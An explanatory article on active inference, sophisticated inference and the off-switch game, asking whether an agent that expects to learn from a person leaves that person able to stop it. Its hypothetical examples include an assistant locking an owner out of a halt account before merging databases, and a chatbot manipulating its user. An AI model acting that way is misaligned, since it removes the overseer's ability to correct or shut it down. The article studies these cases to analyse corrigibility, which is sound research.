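# Sophisticated inference and deference: does an agent that expects to keep learning from a person let that person stop it?

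## Deference, active inference and expected free energy

Active inference is a framework in which perception and action both reduce the same quantity, free energy, under a single probabilistic model of the world. It comes from theoretical neurobiology, and engineers now also use it in machine learning and robotics. Sophisticated inference is a way of planning within this framework in which the agent predicts both what will happen and what it will believe after each possible observation. Deference means leaving a decision to a person, which includes leaving that person able to correct or stop the agent. Sophisticated inference is relevant to deference when the agent expects to learn what a person wants.

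Suppose an assistant runs the office systems of a small firm and has a plan to merge the firm's two customer databases. It is fairly confident, but not certain, that the owner wants this. It can run the merge now, ask the owner, or lock the owner out of the account from which they could halt the job and then run the merge.

One view is that an assistant which expects to keep learning what the owner wants has a reason to leave that access alone, since a command to halt would be good evidence that the merge was a mistake. The best-known version is *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot that knows its estimate of a person's utility may be wrong can have an incentive to let the person switch it off. The opposing view is that an assistant that can predict its own learning can also plan to finish learning quickly and then act with the owner locked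 out. Few authors have brought active inference and the work on off switches together, so much of what one can say about the combination is inferred from the two literatures rather than taken from published results. The database example and its figures are only illustrations.

### Asking, following and staying stoppable

"Deferring to the owner" can mean asking for the owner's input, following that input, or leaving the owner able to step in uninvited. An agent can do any one of these without the others. The assistant might ask ten questions about the merge and ignore the answers. It might obey every instruction it receives but arrange things so that few instructions reach it. Or it might never ask anything but leave the owner's halt button working. That button matters most when the assistant is confident and wrong, because it then sees no need to ask.

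*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) formalises part of this distinction. In its model, the agent makes an early decision that may influence the human, the human either requests shutdown or does not, and the agent then decides whether to comply. An obedient agent shuts down with probability one whenever the human requests it. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever, given the available information, letting the agent continue is worse in expectation than stopping it. The model separates the agent's decision to comply from the shutdown itself, so it also covers a person who switches the agent off directly.

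Carey and Everitt also require what they call caution, meaning that stopping the agent must not itself harm the person in expectation. A merge that corrupts both databases if interrupted would fail this requirement. The off switch (any means by which a person can halt or override the agent) would work, but the owner could not use it without damaging the databases. They also describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user instructs. It learns the user's real values in the process, so it still shuts down whenever shutdown is better for the user. It serves the user's interest in this one respect but leaves the user no control.

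Corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people responsible for them, is broader still. The 2015 list by Nate Soares and colleagues includes repairing broken safety measures and preserving the programmers' ability to intervene even as the system builds new subsystems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) uses two narrower conditions, kept separate: the agent shuts down on request, and it does not try to prevent the request. It drops a further condition, that the agent not try to cause such requests, on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

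Anthropic's constitution for its deployed Claude models draws similar distinctions. Anthropic wants the model to seek clarification when a request is truly ambiguous. Separately, it wants the model to fix a bug the way the user wants even after voicing disagreement, and to be open about declining a task. Not undermining human oversight falls under a different heading, "broad safety", which is meant to hold even if the model has somehow become convinced that ethics requires otherwise.

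The dispute over sophisticated inference is mostly about a person's ability to intervene without being asked. There is little doubt that an agent seeking information will sometimes ask questions.

### What the agent believes

A hidden state is a feature of the world that the agent cannot see directly, such as whether the owner wants the merge. An observation is information the agent receives, such as a message, a click or a complaint. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over hidden states, which it revises by Bayesian updating. It multiplies the probability of each hidden state by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the assistant starts with a 50 per cent belief that the owner wants the merge, and the owner then complains about duplicate entries. If the probability of that complaint is 0.6 when the owner wants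 the merge and 0.4 when the owner doesn't, the assistant's belief rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 60 per cent.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) turns this into a decision problem. It consists of states, observations and actions, along with the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the probability of each observation given the state. The textbook version also includes a reward. Active inference normally replaces the reward with a probability distribution over preferred states or observations, as Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) explain in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*.

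Exact updating often takes too much computation, so an active inference agent looks for the belief with the lowest variational free energy. This number measures how badly a belief, together with the agent's model, accounts for the agent's observations.

### Expected free energy

Variational free energy concerns observations the agent already has. To choose between plans it needs a score for observations it has not yet made, and that score is expected free energy. In the common form that Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, sets out, it is minus pragmatic value minus epistemic value:

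$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o|a)}\big[\ln \tilde P(o)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{Q(o|a)}\big[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(s|o,a)\,\|\,Q(s|a)\big)\big]$$

Here *a* is the action or sequence of actions being evaluated, *o* is an observation and *s* is a hidden state. *Q(o|a)* is the agent's prediction of what it will observe if it does *a*, and 𝔼 means an average over those predictions. The preference distribution *P̃(o)* gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers. *Q(s|a)* is what the agent expects to believe about the hidden state before the new observation, and *Q(s|o,a)* is what it would believe afterwards. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. The first average, pragmatic value, is higher when the agent expects to see what it prefers, and the second, epistemic value, is higher when it expects its beliefs to change. The agent favours plans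 with low *G*.

Suppose the designer gives the assistant a preference of 0.9 for seeing the owner satisfied and 0.1 for seeing the owner dissatisfied. The assistant holds its 60 per cent belief and expects the owner's reaction to a merge to remove all of its uncertainty. Merging now then has a pragmatic value of 0.6 ln 0.9 + 0.4 ln 0.1, about −0.98. Its epistemic value is about 0.67, the amount of uncertainty in a 60/40 belief. Expected free energy is 0.98 − 0.67 = 0.31.

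The same quantity can take the form of risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers, and ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. In the example the reaction follows directly from the owner's wish, so ambiguity is zero, and risk comes to 0.31 as before. (Some papers define risk over hidden states instead of observations, and the two versions then need not agree exactly.)

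Merging without asking gives the agent the full 0.67 of epistemic value, the same as a truthful answer would. Expected free energy depends on how much the agent learns, but not on whether it learns by asking or by presenting the owner with a finished merge. A slot-machine problem in *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) has the same feature. The player does not know which of two outer arms raises their winnings and which lowers them, and choosing either is final. A middle arm pays nothing but reveals which outer arm is the good one. All three arms are informative at first, though the outer two are less so if their payoffs are partly random. The middle arm's main advantage is that the player can still use what it reveals, and an agent can take account of that only if it plans over its own future beliefs.

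### Where the person's wishes sit in the model

Such a model can represent a person's wishes as a hidden state, which the agent infers from what the person says and does. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of alignment on this approach. The agent infers another agent's model of the world, which in active inference includes the other agent's preferences, and then acts to fulfil those preferences. Such an assistant would begin by asking clarifying questions about a request.

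Alternatively, a designer can write the person's wishes straight into the agent's prior preferences, as is usual for goals in general. Torresan and colleagues note that designers have to fix the preference distribution in advance, because active inference agents generally cannot learn what they should do, and they compare the task to designing a reward function. They also found that, in a grid of nine squares, agents with detailed preferences, which specified a square for every time step, reached the goal most reliably but learned least about how the grid worked. The experiment involved no person, but it seems fair to guess that an assistant whose designer has already written in "merge the databases" would likewise have nothing to find out about the owner's wishes before it acts.

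The question of whether the assistant should defer arises only when its preferences refer to the hidden state, so that it prefers whatever outcome the owner turns out to want. The assistant that prefers a satisfied owner meets this condition. A second assistant has the same 60 per cent belief, but a preference of 0.9 for seeing the databases merged and 0.1 for seeing them separate. Asking the owner has the same epistemic value for both assistants, 0.67. Suppose the owner answers no. For the first assistant, merging now has a pragmatic value of ln 0.1, about −2.3, and leaving the databases alone has a value of ln 0.9, about −0.1. For the second assistant these values are reversed, so it merges anyway. It has also learned that the owner would object, which gives it a reason to remove the owner's access first.

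An agent can therefore be curious about a person without serving that person. Friston and colleagues point out that expected free energy reduces to information gain alone if one ignores prior preferences. Such an agent would study the owner but have no preference about how the merge turned out. Da Costa and colleagues state that an agent's curiosity about others can serve cooperative or competitive ends, and that a good model of other minds also helps an agent manipulate them.

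Giving an agent preferences about the person also doesn't guarantee that it will defer to them. Da Costa and colleagues sketch an agent whose only built-in preference is that a person come to little harm. It would learn to obey orders because disobedience tends to cause harm, but the same preference would lead it to override an explicit order when it judged that the person would be better off. They conclude that people should limit such an agent's power to intervene until its grasp of what benefits humans is superhuman. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet built an agent with the abilities it requires.

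Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that as agents gain control over their surroundings, external constraints lose their effect and governance has to work by shaping what the agents prefer. Their evidence is a small maze in which reading a cue raises an agent's control over its future observations from 1 bit to about 1.58 bits. The maze contains no overseer or off switch, so extending the result to governance is conjecture.

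### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by observing something before it decides. Let a merge be worth 10 if the owner wants it and −10 if not, and let leaving the databases alone be worth 0:

- Merge now: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Ask, then merge only if the answer is yes: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

A truthful answer is worth 4, so the assistant should ask its question when asking would reduce its payoff by less than 4. The idea goes back to decision theorists of the 1960s. Ronald Howard defined the value of resolving uncertainty completely. Wei credits Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer with the version for partly reliable observations and applies it to POMDPs. For an agent that decides optimally, the value of an observation is never negative before subtracting what the agent gives up to obtain it.

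Designers of AI assistants already use this calculation. *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to the "clarify-or-commit" problem. The assistant computes the expected gain from each question, subtracts a fixed penalty per question, and acts once no question has a positive net value. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the assistant estimates the gain by simulating users with different intentions and predicting how each would reply.

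Friston and colleagues list "value of information" as another name for epistemic value, but the two can differ. If an unwanted merge in the example were worth 1 instead of −10, the assistant would merge whatever the owner said, so the value of asking would be zero. The epistemic value of the answer would still be 0.67, because the answer would shift the assistant's belief just as far. An assistant that chooses questions by information gain, the approach in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), could therefore favor a question whose answer would not affect what it does. Wei shows that the advantage of planning that takes the next observation into account is at least zero and at most a multiple of the square root of the information gain. An observation must therefore be informative to improve the agent's decision, but even a very informative one may not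 improve it.

Both quantities apply to observations. The owner's access to the halt button is not an observation, so it has value in these calculations only through what it makes possible, such as a halt command from which the assistant learns something, or a halt that prevents a loss the assistant failed to foresee.

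## How an agent plans over its own future beliefs

An agent that plans only as far as its next observation leaves out whatever an answer or a halt button makes possible afterwards. A standard active inference agent predicts what would happen if it took an action. The sophisticated agent that Friston and colleagues describe also works out what it would then believe and what it would do next given that belief. Before an assistant of this kind asks the owner about the merge, it works out that it would merge the databases after a yes and leave them alone after a no.

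The word "sophisticated" comes from economics, where it describes someone who has beliefs about their own or another person's beliefs. In sophisticated inference, the agent has beliefs about its own future beliefs. Planning with a model of another agent extends the basic method.

### The recursion and one branch of it

Let *b* be the agent's current belief, *a* an action it could take now and *o* the observation that might follow. Let *b′* be the belief it would hold after updating on *o*, and *a′* the action it would take next. The score of *a* is then

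$$G(a \mid b) \;=\; G_1(a \mid b) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a,\,b)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(a' \mid b')}\big[\,G(a' \mid b')\,\big]\Big]$$

*G*₁ is the expected free energy of the action on its own. The rest is the average score of later actions, each chosen after an imagined update. *G* appears on both sides because the score of each later action also includes the actions that follow it. The calculation stops at the planning horizon, the last step the agent considers.

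A softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next action:

$$Q(a' \mid b') \;=\; \frac{e^{-G(a' \mid b')}}{\sum_{a''} e^{-G(a'' \mid b')}}$$

The softmax needs the minus sign because the agent favours actions with low scores. The 2020 preprint of *Sophisticated Inference* includes it in the equations for whole plans but omits it from the equations for the recursive scheme, apparently by mistake. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) includes it.

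Take again the assistant that prefers a satisfied owner (0.9 to 0.1) and is 60 per cent sure that the owner wants the merge. Give it two moves, and assume that a merge is irreversible. The assistant doesn't mind whether the answer is yes or no, so each answer has a preference of 0.5. If it leaves the databases alone, the owner's reaction will also reveal what they wanted. The branch in which the assistant asks and the owner says no then goes as follows:

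1. The assistant imagines asking. It predicts a yes with probability 0.6 and a no with probability 0.4. The score of asking by itself is 0.69 − 0.67 = 0.02, where 0.67 is the information it expects from the answer.
2. It imagines hearing a no. In this branch its belief that the owner wants the merge drops from 0.6 to 0.
3. It scores its second move from that new belief. Merging would score −ln 0.1, or 2.30, and leaving the databases alone would score −ln 0.9, or 0.11.
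4. It chooses to leave them alone, and carries the 0.11 back to the start of the branch with a weight of 0.4.

The branch for a yes also ends at 0.11, this time by merging. The same procedure gives totals for the other first moves:

| First move | Score by itself | Average score of the second move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Leave alone | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| Merge | 0.31 | 0.98 | 1.29 |

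An assistant that plans one step ahead prefers merging the databases to leaving them alone. If it plans two steps ahead, it ranks merging last, because an owner who dislikes the merge will still dislike it a step later and the assistant can do nothing about it. Planning two steps ahead also makes the assistant willing to tolerate more irritation from the owner to get an answer. A one-step planner merges without asking once the irritation adds more than 0.29 to the score of asking. A two-step planner keeps asking until the irritation adds more than 0.73, and above that it prefers to wait and see how the owner reacts.

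(The table assumes that the assistant always takes the better second move. Friston and colleagues average over the softmax probabilities instead, which here are 0.9 for the better move and 0.1 for the worse. That raises the second-move score after asking from 0.11 to 0.33 but leaves the order of the first moves unchanged.)

The extra value of asking comes entirely from the assistant's own later choice. If the assistant could lock the owner out, it would score that action the same way, by what it expected to see and learn afterwards.

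### Pruning and computing cost

The tree grows very fast with each extra move. One maze that Friston and colleagues simulated has five actions and 64 hidden states, which gives about 10 billion possible paths over four moves and about a million billion over six. They therefore stop searching a branch once an imagined action or outcome has a probability below 1/16. In the maze, this usually left several hundred paths, which a personal computer could evaluate in a few hundred milliseconds.

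Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023) note in *Sophisticated Learning* that pruning can make the search miss preferred observations deeper in the tree. It can also hide the benefit of deference. Suppose the assistant is 95 per cent sure that the owner wants the merge. The score of merging by itself still includes the 5 per cent chance of a dissatisfied owner, but the search goes no further down that branch. The assistant never works out that the owner would press the halt button, which would stop the merge and save most of the data, so the search leaves out the whole benefit of the button. This happens however large the loss would be, because the threshold for outcomes depends only on their probability. This is an inference from the pruning rule, and Friston and colleagues did not simulate such a case.

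Storing scores for reuse also saves computation, but it too can introduce errors. When Hodson and colleagues turned off this reuse in their own task, the agent survived longer at search depths of five and above, but at depth five the search needed about 28 times as much computation.

### Paying for a cue and losing interest in it

Friston and colleagues tested the method on a version of their slot-machine problem, set in a T-shaped maze. A simulated rat starts at the centre. One upper arm contains a reward and the other a shock, while the lower arm contains a cue that correctly indicates the reward's side 95 per cent of the time. In each of 32 trials, the rat could make two moves, enough to read the cue and then enter an arm. After the first couple of trials, the reward was always on the left, and the rat carried over what it learned from one trial to the next.

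A rat that planned two moves ahead visited the cue and then collected the reward until trial 16, when it began going straight to the left arm. A rat that looked only one move ahead behaved similarly but was less sure of its choices, and it stopped visiting the cue at trial 10. A third rat, whose score included no epistemic value, was indifferent between visiting the cue and staying put, so on some trials it stayed at the centre and learned nothing.

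In the next version of the task, the cue was mildly unpleasant. Visiting it carried a penalty of one, compared with a gap of four between the reward and the shock. The two-step planner still visited it until trial 12. The one-step planner never left the centre. It avoided every shock but got no reward and learned nothing about the maze. Its score for visiting the cue did not include the reward the cue would have helped it collect on the next move.

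An agent that looks ahead will therefore accept some loss to consult an informative source. If the source is a person, the agent could wait for a reply or let the task be delayed. This is the more encouraging part of the result for anyone who hopes such agents will defer.

The rat eventually stopped checking the cue because it expected to learn too little from it to justify the detour, even though the cue was as reliable at trial 17 as at trial 1. Planning further ahead delayed this from trial 10 to trial 16. If the reward had moved to the right arm at trial 17, the rat would have found out by getting a shock.

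These were single runs in a very small maze, and the rat chose its actions without randomness, so the trial numbers don't generalize beyond it. Because the rat couldn't disable the cue and the cue couldn't stop the rat, the simulations are evidence about when an agent seeks information, but they don't test whether it would keep a person able to intervene.

In a larger maze, an 8 × 8 grid with mildly unpleasant squares, the rat again tended to learn only what was useful. When it knew the layout and planned up to three moves ahead, it got stuck behind a barrier near its target. When it planned four moves ahead, it found the shortest route, which sometimes led away from the target. The rat was then tested without knowing the layout. With no preference about where to be, it explored nearly every square in 64 moves. With a preference for the centre, it explored mainly the squares around its route,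 and within four attempts it knew enough to take the shortest path. An assistant with a fixed task might similarly learn mainly what it needs to know about its owner for that task.

### Plans that depend on what the agent finds

Control theory distinguishes an open-loop plan, which is a fixed list of actions, from a closed-loop plan, which specifies what to do for each thing the agent might find along the way. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, illustrate this with a short route that has an obstacle in either its left or its right passage. An open-loop planner scores "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" separately, and both look risky. A closed-loop planner can score "enter, then take whichever passage is open", which makes the short route attractive.

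Replanning after every real observation does not remove the problem. The agent will eventually see which passage is open, but it still chooses its first action by comparing fixed lists of actions, so it may never enter the short route.

Nuijten and de Vries argue that closed-loop planning is what gives sophisticated inference its advantage, and that tree search is only one way to achieve it. They tested this in a small maze in which one of two locations is the goal. A cue reveals which one, but the agent leaves the cue at a random location, so it can't use the information by following a fixed list of moves. The right goal pays 1, the wrong goal costs 1, and a safe fallback pays 0.33. Each planner had 100 attempts:

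| Planner | Visited the cue | Reached the right goal |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 95% |
| Closed-loop planner without tree search | 100% | 98% |
| The same, with later actions unable to depend on findings | 100% | 1% |
| Closed-loop planner without epistemic value | 0% | 44% |
| Standard planning over fixed sequences | 55% | 12% |

The third planner consulted the cue on every attempt but almost never benefited. So when judging whether an agent defers, frequent consultation is weak evidence that the answers affect what it does. To find out whether an assistant takes its owner's replies into account, a developer would have to change the replies and see whether the assistant's actions changed too.

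### When the recursive scheme maximises reward

Most work on off switches concerns agents that maximise expected reward or utility. Whether that work applies to a sophisticated active inference agent depends on how close the agent comes to maximising reward. Da Costa and colleagues proved that the standard scheme can maximise reward when it plans one step ahead but not further, while the recursive scheme can do so over any finite number of steps.

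The benchmark is Bellman optimality, which means achieving the highest possible expected total reward from every state at every time. The classic way to find such a policy is backward induction, which works out the best final action for every situation the agent could be in, then the best action before that, and so on back to the present. The recursive scheme follows the same procedure. The standard scheme instead adds up the scores of every sequence that begins with a given action, including sequences the agent would have no reason to continue once it saw where it had ended up.

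The proof has several conditions:

- The agent knows how its actions change the world, how likely each observation is in each state, and how much reward each state gives.
- Its beliefs are exactly those that Bayes' rule gives, with no approximation.
- Its preferences are concentrated entirely on the states with the highest reward. Formally, the preference for a state is proportional to exp(*βR*), where *R* is the reward, and *β* goes to infinity. This is the zero-temperature limit.
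- The horizon is finite.

The assistant can meet these conditions without knowing what the owner wants, if it knows how the owner's wishes affect what they say and do, and how the reward depends on those wishes. An argument about a reward maximiser with the same model should then also hold for the sophisticated agent. If the assistant misunderstands how the owner expresses their wishes, the first condition no longer holds and the inference fails.

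In practice the match is less exact. Da Costa and colleagues point out that the scheme in *Sophisticated Inference* does not generally compute exact beliefs, so the reward it obtains depends on the quality of its approximations. Pruning takes it further from the ideal. When preferences are less extreme than the limit requires, epistemic value can also lead the agent to give up some reward for information, as Wei has analysed.

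In the proof, when several plans give the same reward and the agent can observe states directly, the scheme picks the one that leads to the widest spread of future states, which the paper describes as keeping options open. This doesn't support deference, because the options are the agent's. Locking the owner out leaves the owner with fewer options, but that counts against a plan only if it narrows the agent's own future or affects the agent's reward.

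### Planning to learn

Friston and colleagues say that their method recovers Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning in the zero-temperature limit. A Bayes-adaptive agent treats its beliefs about how the world works as part of its current state, so learning something moves it to a new state, which it can plan to reach. It seeks information only when it expects the information to lead to more reward, and assigns no separate epistemic value to it.

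The two methods differ in what the agent updates while it imagines the future. In sophisticated inference, the agent updates its beliefs about hidden states, such as whether the owner wants this merge. In the basic form of the method, the agent does not update the fixed parameters of its model, such as how often this owner stays silent when they disapprove. The assistant could learn that rate from experience, but it couldn't plan a series of questions to learn it.

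Hodson and colleagues add this ability and call the result sophisticated learning. In each imagined branch the agent takes these steps:

1. It imagines an action and an observation, and updates its belief about the hidden state.
2. It goes back over earlier steps and revises what it believed about them in light of the new observation. The researchers call this backward smoothing.
3. It adds the result to its running counts of which observations occur in which states, and uses those counts to revise its model.
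4. It scores the next action under the revised model, with credit for how much the model has changed.

The agent uses the imagined counts only for planning. Its real model changes when it makes real observations.

The researchers tested the method in a foraging task on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent has to find food, water and sleep, and it dies if it goes too long without any one of them (20 to 25 steps, depending on the resource). Their locations depend on the season, which the agent can't see directly and which has a 5 per cent chance of changing at each step. A hill in the middle of the grid reveals the season but not where the resources are. The agent knows how the seasons change but must learn where each resource is in each season. A trial lasts at most 100 steps, and learning carries over to the next trial.

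In early trials the sophisticated learning agent survived 8.2 per cent longer on average than sophisticated inference and 35 per cent longer than Bayes-adaptive learning. These figures match the estimates for trial 40, when the three agents survived about 41, 38 and 30 steps. In the first five trials the Bayes-adaptive agent was slightly ahead, probably because the other two spent more time visiting the hill. With its extra planning, sophisticated learning levelled off 40 per cent sooner than sophisticated inference, and the two then performed about equally well.

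The agent was faster because it chose observations for what they would teach it about earlier ones. After finding food in an unknown season, it often went to the hill, learned the season, and worked out which season the food belonged to. An assistant with the same ability could pick the question that would clarify a month of ambiguous instructions. It would then understand its owner sooner, but it would also sooner expect little from further questions.

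The agents also used the hill less when a wrong guess was less dangerous. When the researchers raised the survival limits to 30 steps, all the agents at first ignored the hill and guessed the season. They visited it only when another wrong guess seemed likely to kill them. By analogy, an assistant would consult its owner least when it believed a mistake would do little harm, and that belief could be wrong.

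Planning to learn did not ensure that the agent learned the truth, and sophisticated learning often failed to find the best strategy. An unlikely early observation could lead the agent to associate a resource with the wrong place. It would then keep returning there and die before gathering better evidence. In one season its beliefs about where to find sleep got worse over time, and backward smoothing didn't correct them. Hodson and colleagues attribute this to the combination of starting beliefs, settings and environment, and say that any Bayesian agent can have the same problem. They designed the task to bring out the strengths of their method, so the size of its advantage may not carry over to other problems.

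### Cheaper ways to plan

Recursive tree search would be too slow for most real environments, and much of the work in 2026 is on ways to avoid or limit it. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) keeps the tree but searches it with Monte Carlo methods, which sample branches instead of examining them all. It uses expected free energy to estimate the value of positions at the edge of the search, so the agent can plan further ahead than an exact search would allow.

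A second approach drops the special search procedure. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) treats planning as the same kind of free-energy minimisation the agent uses for perception. The closed-loop planner without tree search in the maze experiment above is an example of this approach. The planner adds terms to the agent's model that favour informative actions, then infers future states and actions together, so each action can depend on the state the agent reaches. Nuijten and de Vries claim only that this reproduces the behaviour of sophisticated inference, and leave open whether it needs less computation.

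Nuijten and de Vries (2026) also applied expected free energy to agents that learn their world model from scratch, in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*. The model is a neural network, and the agent improves each plan by gradient descent, adjusting its actions little by little in whatever direction lowers the score. They tested the agent on four standard control problems in which reward is rare. By its tenth episode, it kept a pendulum upright in 75 per cent of steps and a pole on a moving cart upright in 89 per cent, more than any of the reinforcement learning methods they compared it with. Without the information terms, the agent did not reach the goal in its tenth episode on three of the four problems.

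The information terms were large in states the agent had not visited and shrank as its model improved, after which its preferences determined what it did. The rat made the same shift at trial 16, but this agent had a learned model and continuous movements. When it plans, it values the information a plan should bring but holds its beliefs about the model's parameters fixed. It can therefore seek out informative experience, but unlike an agent that uses sophisticated learning, it cannot work out in advance how it would act after learning from that experience.

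## The view that expected learning keeps the person in control

An assistant that plans over its own future beliefs can foresee that the owner stopping the merge would be evidence against it. If the assistant prefers whatever the owner wants, it would then prefer to stop. If the owner sees the merge coming and lets it run, the merge is probably a good idea. Either way, the assistant does at least as well as it would with the owner locked out. It therefore has no reason to lock the owner out, and usually has a reason not to, even without a separate rule about obedience.

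### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game*, which Hadfield-Menell wrote with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, turns this reasoning into a model of a single decision. A robot is considering an action that would have utility *U* for a person. The person knows *U* but cannot write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot's sole aim is to maximise the person's utility. It moves first and has three options:

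- It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling the off switch.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either switches it off or lets it go ahead.
- It can switch itself off.

| Robot's move | Utility if the person would switch it off | Utility if the person would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Wait | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

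The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the gap between the expected utility of waiting and that of the better alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(U)\,U\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

Here *π(U)* is the probability that the person lets an action of utility *U* go ahead. In the merge example, with stakes of 10 either way and an owner who never errs, Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. This equals the value of a truthful answer, because the owner's choice is a truthful answer that also takes effect.

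The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game, in which an agent maximises a person's utility without knowing what that utility is, and learns about it from the person's behaviour. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) also calls this framework cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and the assistance POMDP. Most methods of learning from feedback treat the person as outside the environment, and the survey links manipulation and tampering to cases where the system can in fact influence the feedback. An assistance game includes the person in the model as a partner with the same payoff, to remove the agent's incentive to game their oversight. The preference-inferring agent that Da Costa and colleagues propose has much the same structure.

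### A person who never errs

The first theorem of *The Off-Switch Game* states that a robot facing a rational person never loses by waiting. A rational person lets the action go ahead exactly when *U* is at least 0. Write *U*⁺ for the gain if the action is good (and 0 otherwise), and *U*⁻ for the size of the loss if it is bad (and 0 otherwise), so that *U* = *U*⁺ − *U*⁻. The proof then takes three steps:

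1. Waiting is worth 𝔼[*U*⁺], since good actions go ahead and the person stops bad ones.
2. Acting at once is worth 𝔼[*U*⁺] − 𝔼[*U*⁻]. Waiting beats it by 𝔼[*U*⁻], the expected loss that the person prevents.
3. Switching off is worth 0. Waiting beats it by 𝔼[*U*⁺], the expected gain that the robot would give up.

The incentive is the smaller of the two margins:

$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[U^-],\ \mathbb{E}[U^+]\} \;\ge\; 0$$

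If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, both margins are positive and the robot strictly prefers to wait, however confident it is. An assistant that is 99 per cent sure about the merge still has an incentive of 0.1 to wait. This incentive is never negative, for the same reason that the value of information is never negative.

The result depends on the link between the person's choice and *U*. Suppose the switch goes off at random, so the action goes ahead with probability *q* whatever its utility. Waiting is then worth *q*𝔼[*U*], which is never more than the larger of 𝔼[*U*] and 0, so the robot would do at least as well by taking the better of two options, acting or switching itself off. Earlier work by Soares and colleagues treated shutdown without this link and at best made an agent indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself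 off.

### A person who sometimes errs

A car driving a toddler to nursery should not offer the child a large red off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* uses this example to introduce its second theorem, which covers people who make mistakes. The person is now "noisily rational", so they rarely err when much is at stake and often err when little is. Formally, *π(U)* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*U*/*η*)), where a larger *η* means more mistakes. The robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The incentive becomes

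$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\pi'(U)\big] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

The slope *π′(U)* measures the person's responsiveness, meaning how much more likely they are to allow an action as its utility rises. *C* is the event that the person corrects the robot by overriding its best guess.

To derive the formula, suppose *μ* is positive, so acting is the best alternative to waiting. Then Δ = 𝔼[*π(U)U*] − *μ*. For a normal distribution, 𝔼[*Uf(U)*] = *μ*𝔼[*f(U)*] + *σ*²𝔼[*f′(U)*] for any smooth function *f*. Setting *f* = *π* gives Δ = *σ*²𝔼[*π′(U)*] − *μ*(1 − 𝔼[*π(U)*]), where 1 − 𝔼[*π(U)*] is the probability of a correction. The case of negative *μ* works the same way, with switching off as the alternative.

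The first term is the benefit of the corrections falling mostly on bad actions, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the loss the corrections would cause if they came at random.

A robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting. If the person never errs, Δ is zero, and waiting is as good as the best alternative. If the person sometimes errs, Δ is below zero, because the robot can only lose by letting them choose. For example, an owner with *η* = 5 allows an action worth 5 about 73 per cent of the time. If an assistant values the merge at 2 on average, Δ is about 2.1 when the standard deviation of its belief is 10, but about −0.8 when the standard deviation is 1.

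One remedy is to build the robot to stay very uncertain. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot whose belief was more spread out than the evidence justified had more incentive to wait but produced less value for the person, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. The paper recommends that designers represent the robot's uncertainty accurately.

A robot whose model contains an error can fail to defer to the person. In an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a programming error makes the robot carry on against the person's recommendation to shut down in 5 per cent of cases, losing 50 units of utility each time. This lowers expected utility by 2.5. Since nobody can gain more than 2 from the game, expected utility is negative whatever the person does.

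Normal beliefs and this particular pattern of mistakes are convenient assumptions, and the analysis doesn't need them. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that for any belief and any pattern of error the robot's choice depends on just five numbers. They are the probability *p* that the action is good, its average gain *g* if good, its average loss *l* if bad, the probability *r*₊ that the person allows a good action, and the probability *r*₋ that the person stops a bad one. Acting beats waiting when

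$$p\,(1-r_+)\,g \;>\; (1-p)\,r_-\,l$$

The left side is the expected cost of good actions that the person wrongly blocks, and the right side is the expected benefit of bad ones that they rightly stop. (The published inequality contains a slip; this version follows from the paper's definitions.)

When the gain and the loss are equal and the person is equally reliable in both cases, the condition reduces to *p* > *r*. An assistant that is 95 per cent sure should then defer only to an owner who is right more than 95 per cent of the time. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes the off-switch game with two similar probabilities, one for the person's preference and one for their rationality. If an unwanted merge caused a loss of 100 instead of 10, the same assistant should defer even to an owner who was right 66 per cent of the time. The assistant therefore has the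 most reason to defer when mistakes are most harmful, provided that it knows they are.

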